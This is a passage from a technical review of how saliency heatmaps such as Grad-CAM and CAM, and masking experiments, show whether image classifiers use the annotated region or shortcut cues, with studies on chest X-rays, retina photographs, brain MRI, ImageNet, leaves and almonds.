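PACE's advantage also depends on how the predicted box is drawn and which dataset is used. Qiu designed PACE using the same annotated boxes used to score it, because ChestX-ray14 has no separate set for development. When Qiu drew the predicted box around the area containing the map's peak instead of the largest area, PACE's accuracy over all annotated boxes fell from 64% to 42%, below both standard maps. On CheXlocalize, with the same settings, PACE scored 4.2 points above Grad-CAM but 5.6 points below CAM.

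### A classifier whose map is its decision

All these maps are attempts to describe a classifier from the outside. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, instead built a classifier that produces its decision from a map. It cuts each X-ray into an 8 by 8 grid of patches, and the same network scores each patch without any information from the others. The score for the whole image is the average of the patch scores $z_i$, which a standard function $\sigma$ converts to a probability:

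$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64}z_i\Big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Suppose four patches contain the lesion and score 40 each, and the other sixty score −2 each. The total is 160 − 120 = 40, the average is 0.625, and the probability is 0.65. If the lesion patches looked like the rest and also scored −2, the average would be −2 and the probability 0.12. With this design, the patch scores show exactly how much each part of the image added to the result.

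This removes one of the three causes of a low localisation score, because the map shows exactly how the patches combine. If the highest-scoring patch lies outside the annotated region, that patch did contribute most to the prediction, so either the classifier uses something other than the finding or the outline leaves out part of the evidence.

The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. Wienholt and colleagues trained MedicalPatchNet on CheXpert and compared it with an ordinary EfficientNetV2-S, the same network but given the whole image at once. Over the ten CheXlocalize findings, the average AUROC was 0.907 for MedicalPatchNet and 0.908 for the ordinary network. Pneumonia, which is not one of the ten, was an exception, with an AUROC of 0.815 for patches of 64 by 64 pixels and 0.906 for patches of 256 by 256. Detecting pneumonia therefore seems to require information from a wider area.

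The next table gives hit rates on CheXlocalize. The raw map shows the patch scores, and the scaled map multiplies them by the predicted probability. The Grad-CAM map comes from the ordinary network.

| Finding | Raw patch map (%) | Scaled patch map (%) | Grad-CAM (%) | Radiologists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 39.5 | 49.3 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Atelectasis | 38.9 | 49.0 | 40.6 | 87.0 |
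| Cardiomegaly | 26.9 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 97.2 |
| Consolidation | 48.2 | 54.0 | 51.6 | 51.0 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 60.1 | 64.8 | 65.0 | 76.9 |
| Widened central chest | 32.0 | 41.9 | 39.2 | 95.7 |
| Lung lesion | 56.4 | 28.1 | 21.6 | 85.0 |
| Pleural effusion | 37.2 | 46.6 | 30.8 | 71.8 |
| Pneumothorax | 79.4 | 49.8 | 19.5 | 100.0 |
| Support devices | 66.8 | 40.9 | 27.2 | 93.3 |
| Mean | 48.5 | 47.1 | 37.6 | 81.4 |

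The figures for pneumothorax and lung lesions are very uncertain, because the test set has only about 10 and 14 X-rays with these findings.

The raw map's mean hit rate is about 11 points above Grad-CAM's but 33 points below the radiologists'. So a large gap remains even with a map that can't misrepresent the classifier. The classifier may still use the finding when the map's highest point falls outside it, as happens in half of the X-rays, because the patches on the finding may together contribute more than that point does. The hit rate also includes X-rays on which the classifier may have missed the finding.

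The raw and scaled maps have different hit rates, even though multiplying every patch score by the same positive number can't move a map's highest point. The likely reason is that the researchers can smooth a map by shifting the X-ray several times and averaging the results, and each shifted copy has its own probability. A smoothed map therefore describes the decision on any one copy only approximately.

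On X-rays where the finding was present and the map highlighted an area, Grad-CAM had the highest average IoU, at 0.227, compared with 0.164 for the raw patch map and 0.168 for the scaled one. When the researchers included false alarms and missed findings, Grad-CAM had the lowest, at 0.052, compared with 0.056 for the raw map and 0.069 for the scaled one. False alarms have an IoU of zero, so this wider average partly measures how well a map stays blank when the finding is absent. Scaling by the probability helps because it fades the map when the classifier gives the finding a low probability. Wienholt and colleagues consider the wider average more relevant in a clinic, but the narrower one is better evidence of how well the highlighted area matches the outline.

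There are signs of both remaining causes. In one example, the classifier wrongly predicted a pneumothorax and the patch map traced the patient's chest tube, which suggests the same shortcut that Kina and Petersen found. For cardiomegaly, the outline may be a poor guide to the evidence, because radiologists mark the whole heart but an enlarged heart differs from a normal one mainly in where its edges are. A classifier that relies on those edges could use appropriate evidence and still score badly.

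Larger outlines were hit more often here too. In their supplement, Wienholt and colleagues split the outlines for each finding at the median size. The hit rate for pleural effusion was 79% for the larger outlines and 35% for the rest, and for atelectasis it was 75% and 36%. As with Grad-CAM, some of this difference arises because larger outlines are easier to hit by chance.

### Does accuracy predict localisation?

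The per-finding results on ChestX-ray14 show some connection between accuracy and localisation. Among the eight findings with boxes, DenseNet-121 had its lowest AUROCs on infiltration (0.68), pneumonia (0.70) and nodules (0.73). These are also the only three findings on which CAM failed to score above its strongest control on the looser of Qiu's two measures. A network that can barely detect a finding has little information about where it is. However, the pattern could also arise without a direct link if these findings are vague, because doctors may then disagree about both the label and the box.

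Among the findings the network detected better, accuracy was a poor predictor of localisation. CAM scored above its control on atelectasis, masses, effusion and pneumothorax, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, but the difference was reliable for only two. Cardiomegaly had the highest AUROC of the eight findings, at 0.87, but a fixed box could match CAM's localisation of it.

Support devices give the most direct comparison, because two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy have very different hit rates. Wienholt and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.966 and 0.971 for this finding, whether the network scored small patches, larger ones or the whole image. The hit rate was 67% for the raw patch map and 27% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network. An AUROC of about 0.97 is therefore compatible with either hit rate, but because both the classifier and the map differ between the two figures,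 we can't tell which is responsible for the gap.

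## What classifiers can predict when the region is hidden

Researchers can test how well a classifier predicts without a region in two ways. They can train a new network on images with the region hidden. If it predicts well, the rest of the image contains information about the label. They can also take a network trained on intact images and hide the region only during testing. If it still predicts well, that network can use the information in the rest of the image.

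In the hospital example, every scan with a lesion also had a marker, so a new network trained with the lesions covered could reach 100% accuracy from the markers alone. Classifier A, which responds only to the lesion, would give every covered scan the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. Classifier C would give a score of 0.6 to the scans with a marker and 0.1 to the others, for an AUROC of 1. The new network's accuracy is evidence about the scans, while the two AUROCs are evidence about classifiers A and C. Wallis and Buvat's finding in the brain-tumour slices was also about the images.

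Neither test shows how much a network uses the surroundings when the region is visible, because it might rely on them only when the region is missing.

### Chest X-rays without the lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, ran both tests on 93,203 X-rays from PadChest in which software had already outlined the lungs. They used five versions of each X-ray: the full image, the image without the lungs, the lungs alone, the image without the whole rectangle around the lungs, and that rectangle alone. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each version to detect five findings, then tested every network on all five versions.

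When the training and test images were masked in the same way, the AUROC for pleural effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93. Masking the rectangle removes much of the image, including most of the heart, but networks trained and tested on the remaining pixels still had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for every finding, with pneumonia the lowest. Information about all five findings is therefore available outside the rectangle.

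The networks trained on full X-rays could use some of the information outside the lungs. For effusion, their AUROC was 0.86 with the lungs removed and 0.47, slightly below chance, with only the lungs visible. They also did better on the other four findings with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible.

Networks trained on the lung images could detect effusion well, so the images contain useful information despite the ordinary networks' AUROC of 0.47. The ordinary networks may rely on other parts of the X-ray, or lungs cut out of their surroundings may be too unfamiliar. The exact lung outline is probably also part of the problem, because an effusion collects in the space around the lung and the outline can leave out the fluid. The ordinary networks' AUROC rose to 0.91 when they were shown the full rectangle instead. Some of the 0.86 "without the lungs" may therefore come from the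 disease itself.

This explanation works less well when the whole rectangle is missing, since the rectangle should contain most of the fluid. The networks might instead infer facts about the patient. The journal version of *Mask of Truth* (2025) tests how well such facts predict the findings, using a simple model that receives only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Its AUROC was 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. The networks trained without the rectangle did better than this model on every finding, so they probably used more than these three facts.

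The researchers also tested the networks trained on full X-rays while gradually enlarging the masks. For most findings, the largest drop in performance came only when the mask hid most of the image. The networks detected pneumonia better than chance until the whole image was hidden. In the opposite test, the researchers began with only the lungs visible and gradually revealed their surroundings. The networks came close to their full-image scores only when a wide margin around the lungs was visible. Some of the useful information therefore seems to lie just outside the lungs, and some much further away.

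Sourget and colleagues tested whether a doctor could use what remained by giving 75 X-rays, spread over the five versions, to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five findings, and the resident identified 2. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the researchers had removed only the lungs. This suggests that the networks use cues that doctors don't, although the researchers tested only one reader, who also found some of the full images difficult.

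Some of these cues are easy to identify. The researchers used SHAP, which hides different combinations of image segments and calculates each segment's contribution from the changes in output. In one X-ray, both a pacemaker and the heart itself raised the score for an enlarged heart. With the lungs removed, SHAP highlighted areas at the edge of the image where the researchers saw no obvious reason for the prediction. They suggest that a cue spread over the whole image, such as scanner noise, might not show up in SHAP maps.

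### Eye photographs and the size of the mask

The same study includes a task in which hiding the region removed nearly all the useful information. Doctors look for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 photographs of the retina in which experts had outlined the disc. These are the AUROCs for networks trained and tested on the same version:

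| Version of the photograph | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Disc removed, exact outline | 0.58 |
| Disc removed, rectangle | 0.44 |
| Disc alone, exact outline | 0.78 |
| Disc alone, rectangle | 0.64 |

With the disc hidden, the networks performed close to chance. But in both cases, AUROC was higher when the mask followed the disc's exact outline than when it was a rectangle, and the outline shows how large the disc is. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, which doctors diagnose partly from the size of the cup, a hollow in the disc, relative to the whole disc.

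To test whether the networks responded to size, the researchers enlarged the masks for only one group of photographs, healthy or glaucoma. Enlarging the glaucoma masks raised the AUROC of the networks trained without the disc, up to a point. The networks trained on the disc alone reached an AUROC of 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there, so a slightly larger visible area was enough to separate the two groups perfectly.

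Enlarging the mask around a visible disc also exposes a ring of retina that was absent from the training images, so the networks may have responded to the ring as well as to the size. Either way, a cue created by the mask can dominate the score. This problem differs from ignoring the annotated region, because a network could depend entirely on the optic disc and still use the wrong property of it. Neither a heatmap centred on the disc nor a drop in the score after removing the disc would reveal this.

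Covering the region with a rectangle hides its exact shape but not its size. A rectangle around the lungs still shows how tall and wide they are, and one around the disc shows its diameter. Using the same rectangle for every image would hide the size too, but it would cover more of the surroundings.

### Brain outlines in Alzheimer's disease

Preparing the images can sometimes make a cue easier to use. Before training a network on brain MRI, researchers often run software that removes the skull and everything else around the brain, which leaves a sharp edge against an empty background. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) studies how this step affects networks that distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people.

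They used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, and kept each person's scans in the same part of the training and test split. Besides the ordinary greyscale scans, they made black-and-white versions by turning every point brighter than a threshold white and every other point black. This removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps shapes. They trained separate networks on each version, with up to 30 runs per version, and these were the average accuracies:

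| Version of the scan | Skull left in | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Once the software had removed the skull, discarding the brain's texture lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points. The low threshold keeps the most tissue, so its images are the closest to a plain silhouette of the brain, but accuracy on them was still 78.1%. The higher thresholds also preserve the shape of inner structures, such as the fluid-filled ventricles and the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

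These figures show that shape alone is enough for nearly the same accuracy. The black-and-white scores come from other networks, though, so they don't show that a network trained on greyscale scans relies on shape. The evidence that it does is less direct. The greyscale network's heatmaps concentrated on the edge of the brain and had a correlation of 0.58 with those of the network trained on near-silhouettes, but only 0.13 with those of the greyscale network trained with the skull left in.

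Tinauer and colleagues call this a shortcut, which is debatable because brains lose volume in Alzheimer's disease and doctors already use this loss as a marker. The researchers worry that removing the skull steers the network towards volume loss and away from finer changes in the tissue.

In *An unexpected confounder*, Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024) found in several MRI collections that brain shape can also predict a label when it has no medical relevance. They report that warping every brain so that its contours line up with the others removes the effect. But Tinauer and colleagues had already warped their scans to a standard brain, and the outlines were still informative. Tinauer and colleagues note that this kind of warping doesn't fully correct for the loss of tissue, which differs between parts of the brain.

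The table also shows that a newly trained network can miss information that is in the images. With the skull left in, accuracy was 78.0% on the high-threshold scans and 71.1% on the greyscale scans, although the high-threshold scans are black-and-white versions that contain nothing the greyscale ones don't. A trained network's accuracy is therefore a lower limit on the information available, and a failure to learn is weaker evidence that information is absent than a success is that it is present.

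### Photographs without their objects

Outside medicine, Bersch, Tran and Roig (*How Far Is Too Far?*, 2026) tested 35 existing networks without retraining them. They removed the main object from photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and filled the gap with a generative network. A person supervised the filling and kept only results that looked convincing, which left 1,137 backgrounds.

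Six representative networks still predicted the missing object's class correctly 13.3% of the time on average, where chance is 0.1%. When the correct class only had to be among a network's five highest-scoring classes, the best of the 35 networks reached about 40%, compared with 0.5% by chance. About a quarter of the wrong answers fell among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object, roughly nine times the chance rate. Other wrong answers described something still in the picture, such as "seashore" for a coastal scene.

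The object mattered much more than its background. The six networks scored only 12 to 16 percentage points lower on objects alone, set against plain black, white or noise backgrounds, than on the original photographs. Traces of the object may also have survived the filling, which would inflate the background scores.

Bersch and colleagues then tested whether backgrounds affect predictions while the object is visible. They pasted objects onto the backgrounds to make 953,862 new pictures, and ranked these by how different the object was from the one that originally stood there. They measured this difference from the weights that ten trained networks use to recognise each class. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are one network's weights for classes $i$ and $j$, the difference is

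$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert},$$

which is 0 when the weights point in the same direction. The researchers put the values from the ten networks on a common scale and averaged them.

All 35 networks became less accurate as the mismatch grew, losing between 9 and 19 percentage points from the best-matched pictures to the worst-matched. The average loss was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after the researchers adjusted for the objects' size and position and for the difficulty of individual backgrounds and cut-outs. So these networks use the background even when the object is present, which the test with missing objects could not show.

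The effect holds on average, but 76 of the 260 backgrounds in this test showed the opposite trend, with accuracy rising as the mismatch grew. These were more often streets, rooms and other human settings than natural scenes. The result also depends on how one measures the mismatch. When the researchers compared classes by the visual similarity of example photographs, accuracy first fell and then recovered to slightly above its starting level.

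When a network gives a wrong answer on a mismatched background, it has sometimes still detected the object. In a vision transformer, the researchers found pictures in which many patches supported the correct class but the final prediction was wrong. The correct class was among the top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases.

### Leaves and almonds

Classifiers score much lower on two other collections when the object is missing. In *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) trained a network to sort photographs of tomato, potato and pepper leaves into 15 classes of diseased and healthy plants. Its accuracy was 98.97% on the full photographs, 96.62% on the leaves alone and 23.58% on the backgrounds alone.

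Guessing uniformly at random would score 6.7%, but always naming the largest class would score about 15.5%, that class's share of the collection. The network's result on backgrounds is only 8 points above that higher baseline. Its macro-F1, which weights every class equally, was 0.26, compared with about 0.02 for always naming the largest class, so the network wasn't just repeating one answer.

Some of that remaining accuracy may come from the leaves. The researchers separated leaf from background by colour, which they acknowledge can fail on discoloured leaves, so brown or yellow patches of disease could remain in the "background" image. The hole left by the leaf also keeps its shape, which may help to tell a potato plant from a tomato plant.

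The study summarises its result with a "background bias coefficient", the share of accuracy lost when only the background is visible:

$$\frac{98.97-23.58}{98.97}=0.762.$$

Molhi and colleagues interpret this coefficient as meaning that about 76% of the network's predictive ability comes from the leaf. But the network kept 98% of its accuracy with the leaf alone and 24% with the background alone. These add up to more than 100% because the two parts contain overlapping information, so one can't divide the accuracy between them. A network that ignored backgrounds also wouldn't score 1. If it guessed evenly among the classes when shown only a background, its coefficient would be 0.93.

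A more serious limitation is that the network's final training was designed to make it ignore the background, using equal shares of original photographs, leaves on black, and leaves on random backgrounds. The network from the first stage of training, which learned only from the original photographs, had an accuracy of 99.13%, but the study reports no background-only score for it. The final network's low score on backgrounds may be a result of its special training, so it is weak evidence of how other networks trained on these photographs behave.

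*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides the clearest case in which the surroundings contain no useful information. Its images come from a food-sorting machine and show objects photographed one at a time as they fell past a camera in front of a uniform blue light. One task is to distinguish seven classes of almonds and almond parts. The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on each of three versions of the images: the originals, images with the background replaced by plain blue, and images with the almond replaced by plain blue. They then tested each trained network on all three versions.

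| Training images | Tested on originals | Tested without background | Tested without almond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.60% | 91.35% | 13.97% |
| Without background | 95.79% | 94.97% | 13.97% |
| Without almond | 18.81% | 18.81% | 18.81% |

The network trained without almonds scored exactly 18.81% on every version, as it would if it always gave the same answer. Guessing evenly among the seven classes would give 14.3%. The network's training error also stayed near the level expected from guessing. Unlike the X-ray and retina masks, the blue fill resembled the real background, so it left little or no outline to learn from.

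A new network couldn't learn from the background, and the existing network couldn't classify images without the almond. These results agree and, together with the 95.60% accuracy on the original images, are strong evidence that the ordinary network depends on the almond. The Alzheimer's study showed that a network can miss information, but a cue that the same architecture can't learn in isolation is unlikely to explain such high accuracy.

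The almond results also provide a rare measurement of how much editing itself lowers accuracy. Replacing the real background with plain blue lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 4 points, although that background seems to contain nothing useful. Retraining on the edited images recovered most of the loss, so the edit had removed little information about the almonds. Without the retrained network, someone could easily have mistaken the 4-point drop for reliance on the background.

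### When the surroundings are legitimate evidence

A high score with the annotated region hidden is a problem only if the classifier relies on cues it shouldn't use. Fluid just outside a lung outline is part of the disease, and so is the loss of brain volume in Alzheimer's disease. If a classifier uses these signs, the annotation is too narrow for the question, and the classifier isn't taking a shortcut. Using a pacemaker to predict an enlarged heart would be a shortcut. Pacemakers may be more common in people with enlarged hearts, but they don't enlarge the heart, and a patient who needs the diagnosis may not have one.

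Other cues are harder to sort. The direction of the X-ray beam changes how large the heart looks, and the resident in Sourget and colleagues' study said that one diagnosis would depend heavily on knowing it. A classifier that uses the direction to correct its estimate of heart size does what a radiologist would do. But when patients are too ill to stand, hospitals often X-ray them with the beam travelling from front to back, so a classifier could also treat that direction as a sign of illness. Hiding the lungs can't separate these two uses, because both rely on the same information.

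Water in a photograph raises the chance that the animal is aquatic, and a person would also use this cue if the animal were hard to make out. Whether a classifier should use it depends on where people will use the classifier. The cue helps as long as new photographs have the same mix of animals and settings, but it misleads when, for example, a duck is standing on a road.

Testing at another hospital can help distinguish the two kinds of cue, since signs produced by a disease should be more stable than local habits or equipment. Sourget and colleagues tested the networks on 22,004 X-rays from ChestX-ray14. Those trained without the lungs or the rectangle around them had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63 across the five findings, much lower than on PadChest, as would be expected if they had learned cues specific to PadChest.

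However, the networks trained on the lungs alone did little better, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60, and those trained on full X-rays reached only 0.56 to 0.72. All the external images were full X-rays, so the networks trained on masked images were tested on a kind of image that was not in their training data. Some of the drop may come from this mismatch rather than the change of hospital. Masking the external X-rays to match each network's training images would separate the two effects.

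## Why a heatmap can miss a region that the classifier uses

Grad-CAM scores the cells of a network's last feature maps, and the heatmap displays those scores as if they belonged to the pixels underneath. Either step can move heat away from a lesion that the classifier uses.

### How many cells a tumour covers

ResNet-50 halves the width and height of its grid five times, so each cell of the last stage spans 32 × 32 pixels. The 384-pixel slices that Akter and colleagues used therefore give 384/32 = 12 cells per side, or 144 in total. A tumour that covers a share $\rho$ of the slice covers about $144\rho$ cells.

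Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured tumour areas in BRISC 2025, another collection of brain MRI slices, after cropping each slice to the brain. Their own network ends in an 8 by 8 grid. The 12 by 12 figures below follow from the same areas:

| Tumour type | Average share of image | Cells, 8 by 8 | Cells, 12 by 12 | Grad-CAM hit rate, 8 by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 4.66% | 2.98 | 6.7 | 46.9% |
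| Glioma | 3.86% | 2.47 | 5.6 | 9.4% |
| Pituitary | 1.41% | 0.90 | 2.0 | 1.3% |

A typical pituitary tumour covers about two cells of a 12 by 12 grid, and probably fewer on Akter and colleagues' slices, which include the whole head.

The grid also limits relevance mass accuracy. A square tumour exactly one cell wide would measure about 21 mm on Akter and colleagues' slices. The best possible map puts all its heat in one cell, and interpolation then spreads it into a pyramid two cells wide. The tumour gets 56% of the mass if it lies exactly on the cell and 25% if it sits where four cells meet. For a tumour 10 mm wide, these limits fall to 18% and 6%. Akter and colleagues measured 3.21% for pituitary tumours, which is below all of these limits, so the coarse grid alone can't explain it unless most of the tumours are only about 5 mm wide.

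On BRISC, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method hit 7.3% of pituitary tumours when it used only the 8 by 8 grid, and 27.7% when they added a 30 by 30 grid from an earlier layer. The network, its predictions and the outlines were identical, so the difference comes entirely from the map. The higher hit rate doesn't make the finer map more faithful. On a sample of 180 slices of all tumour types, its insertion score was about the same (0.847 against 0.845) and its deletion score was worse (0.510 against 0.453).

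Grid size doesn't explain all the differences in the table either. Gliomas and meningiomas cover similar numbers of cells but have very different hit rates. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise gliomas partly by swelling outside the outline. For pituitary tumours, Grad-CAM's median enrichment was 0.84, less than a uniform map would give. Blurring alone wouldn't produce such a low value, because a tumour under the brightest cell would still get more than an even share of the heat.

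### What information reaches each cell

The receptive field of a cell is the part of the image that can affect its value. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i,$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the step by which the filter in layer $i$ moves. The product is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions when they reach layer $l$. Filters one position wide add nothing, which leaves these layers in ResNet-50:

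| Part of the network | Filters | Distance between positions (pixels) | Added width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | one, 7 wide | 1 | 6 |
| Pooling | one, 3 wide | 2 | 4 |
| Stage 1 | three, 3 wide | 4 | 24 |
| Stage 2 | four, 3 wide | 8 | 64 |
| Stage 3 | six, 3 wide | 16 | 192 |
| Stage 4 | three, 3 wide | 32 | 192 |

These add up to 482, and the extra 1 in the formula gives 483 pixels, the figure Araujo and colleagues publish. Some versions of ResNet-50 halve the grid at a slightly different point in each stage, and for these the total is 427 pixels. Both are wider than a 384-pixel slice, so a cell in the middle of the grid can respond to any pixel in the slice, although only 0.7% of the pixels lie beneath it.

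Pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually have more influence on the cell, because more paths through the network connect them to it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this influence follows a bell curve and that the area with real influence is only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. Heat on a cell is therefore more likely to reflect nearby tissue than distant tissue. But a cell next to a tumour can be hot because of the tumour, and a cell on the tumour because of the bone beside it. The patch classifier for chest X-rays avoids this problem because each score depends on only one patch.

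### The class-activation identity

In many networks, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the last feature maps go through global average pooling, which replaces each map with its average. A linear layer then computes the class score. If $w_k^c$ is the weight of feature map $k$ for class $c$, $b_c$ is a constant and $Z$ is the number of cells, then

$$y^c=b_c+\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}.$$

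The class activation map is $M^c_{ij}=\sum_k w_k^cA^k_{ij}$. Swapping the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_{i,j}M^c_{ij}=Z\,(y^c-b_c).$$

So the map sums to the class score, apart from the constants. Each cell contributes exactly $M^c_{ij}/Z$ to the score, so setting its features to zero would change the score by that amount.

Grad-CAM gives the same map here, apart from the negative values and the factor $Z$, because the derivative of the score with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w_k^c/Z$ at every location, so averaging does not change it. Chapagai and colleagues compared the two calculations on eight X-rays. After allowing for the factor $Z$, they found a largest difference of about 0.000015, on maps that peaked at 31.25.

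The identity can hold even when the map highlights the wrong pixels. For example, suppose an image is a strip of three patches with a lesion in the first. The network measures lesion evidence as 1, 0, 0, but its last layer takes each cell's value from the patch to its left, so the feature map is 0, 1, 0. With a weight of 3 and no constant, the class activation map is 0, 3, 0 and the score is 1. The map still adds up to three times the score, but all its heat is on a patch that contributed nothing to the score. Training wouldn't correct this, because the average is the same wherever the evidence ends up. A real network is unlikely to shift everything by a whole cell, but wide receptive fields allow smaller shifts.

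Removing the negative values also changes the map's sum. If a map's four cells are 6, 2, −3 and −1, their average is 1, but Grad-CAM shows only the 6 and the 2. It would show the same heatmap if the last two cells were 0, which would make the average 2.

A third complication arises when the classifier must choose one of several classes, such as the three tumour types. The probabilities depend only on differences between the class scores, so if the skull adds 5 to every score, it appears in every class's map but does not affect the prediction.

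The identity normally holds at the last stage of a ResNet-50, so Akter and colleagues' maps should correctly show which cells raised the pituitary score. The maps don't establish which pixels activated those cells, or whether the same cells also raised the scores of the other two classes.

### Heat on pixels that cannot affect the output

Networks without global average pooling can use the same feature differently in different places, but Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) prove that, as a result, Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that have no influence on the score.

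Their theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, a pooling step and one linear layer. They set to zero every linear weight attached to the lower half of the pooled maps and draw all other weights at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}]\ \ge\ \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m_{ij}\rVert_2.$$

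The feature maps are $h$ by $w$ before pooling and $h'$ by $w'$ after. $m_{ij}$ is the patch of the image that the filters cover at position $(i, j)$. The right-hand side is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, including in the disconnected half.

This result is modest by itself. With random weights, the total at each location is as likely to be negative as positive, and removing the negative values leaves a positive average. The theorem covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer, so the experiment on a trained network is stronger evidence.

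For that experiment, the researchers modified VGG-16 and trained it on ImageNet. The last feature maps measure 14 by 14, and the researchers kept all weights from the bottom nine rows to the next layer at zero. The top five rows have wide receptive fields, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24%) could not affect the output. The network's accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same design without this restriction.

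They then made pictures with two objects of the same class, one of them in the blocked strip. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, a shorter version for the 2025 IJCAI conference, reports how much of each map fell on that strip. The measure is the square root of the sum of squared scores in the strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. On a scale from 0 to 100, a correct map scores 0 and a uniform one about 49. On pictures made by combining ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM averaged 22.7, Score-CAM 19.9, Grad-CAM++ 28.8 and Eigen-CAM 51.7. Only HiResCAM scored 0, because it multiplies each location by its own gradient, which is zero in the disconnected rows.

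Suppose a filter responds to fur. Fur in the upper part of the picture raises the score for "dog", so the filter gets a positive weight. Grad-CAM then also applies this weight to the fur of the second dog, which the classifier can't use.

The same design also forces HiResCAM into the opposite error, since a method can be right about every cell and still miss pixels that the classifier uses. HiResCAM's heat comes only from the top five rows of cells, so after interpolation it stops at about pixel row 88. But pixels down to row 170 can affect the output. HiResCAM therefore leaves nearly half of the usable picture blank, whatever that part contains, although its lowest rows probably have little influence.

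### Tests where the usable region is known

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built a more systematic test of the same kind. They made 2 by 2 grids of ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. An earlier test, the grid pointing game, runs a network on such a grid and measures what share of the positive attribution for a class falls on that class's photograph. Evenly spread attribution scores 25%. However, the other photographs can also affect the network's score for the class. In one grid with two breeds of dog, features of one dog influenced the network's score for the other breed, so a heatmap that highlighted the first dog was not necessarily wrong.

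Their stricter version, DiFull, processes the four photographs separately and gives each its own classification layer. The score for the top-left photograph then can't depend on the other three, and any heat on them is wrong. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that highlight a class wherever it appears. The researchers computed 2,000 maps per method on VGG11 and ResNet-18. These are the results when they applied the methods at the last convolutional layer:

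| Method | Result on DiFull | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient | Near-perfect | The gradient is zero on disconnected photographs |
| Layer-CAM | Near-perfect | It weights each location separately |
| Occlusion | Good, with some heat across borders | Covering a disconnected photograph changes nothing, but a patch can overlap two photographs |
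| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | Heat on both photographs of the repeated class | They use one weight per feature map |
| RISE | Noisy on about half of the grids | Its random masks cover connected and disconnected photographs together |

In a third version, the receptive fields could reach slightly into neighbouring photographs, which is closer to how ordinary networks work. Rao and colleagues report in their supplement that the results barely changed.

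Grad-CAM's failure here depends on the separate classification layers. In an ordinary ResNet-18, every location contributes to the score through the same weights, so a second dog would raise the score for "dog". The result therefore shows a risk for networks that treat locations differently, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM misweights the cells of an ordinary ResNet.

A near-perfect score on DiFull is also easy for gradient-based methods to achieve. When applied at the input pixels, where the coarse grid is no longer a problem, these methods did badly on the ordinary grid pointing game, with positive attributions almost as common outside the correct photograph as inside it. Heavily blurring the Integrated Gradients maps made them score better than Grad-CAM on VGG11, so part of the problem was noise between neighbouring pixels. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull can identify impossible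 attributions but can't check how a method distributes heat within the connected photograph.

An older test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones to see whether the map changes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the best-known version, from 2018, in which Guided Backpropagation kept tracing the outline of a bird after the network had lost everything it had learned, while Grad-CAM's maps changed a lot. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recently randomised only the final classification layer of their brain-tumour network, and the new Layer-CAM maps still had a correlation of 0.92 with the originals, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM. So Layer-CAM and Guided Backpropagation do well on DiFull, which rules out one kind of error, but badly on weight randomisation, which rules out another, and Grad-CAM does the reverse.

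### High scores for the wrong reason

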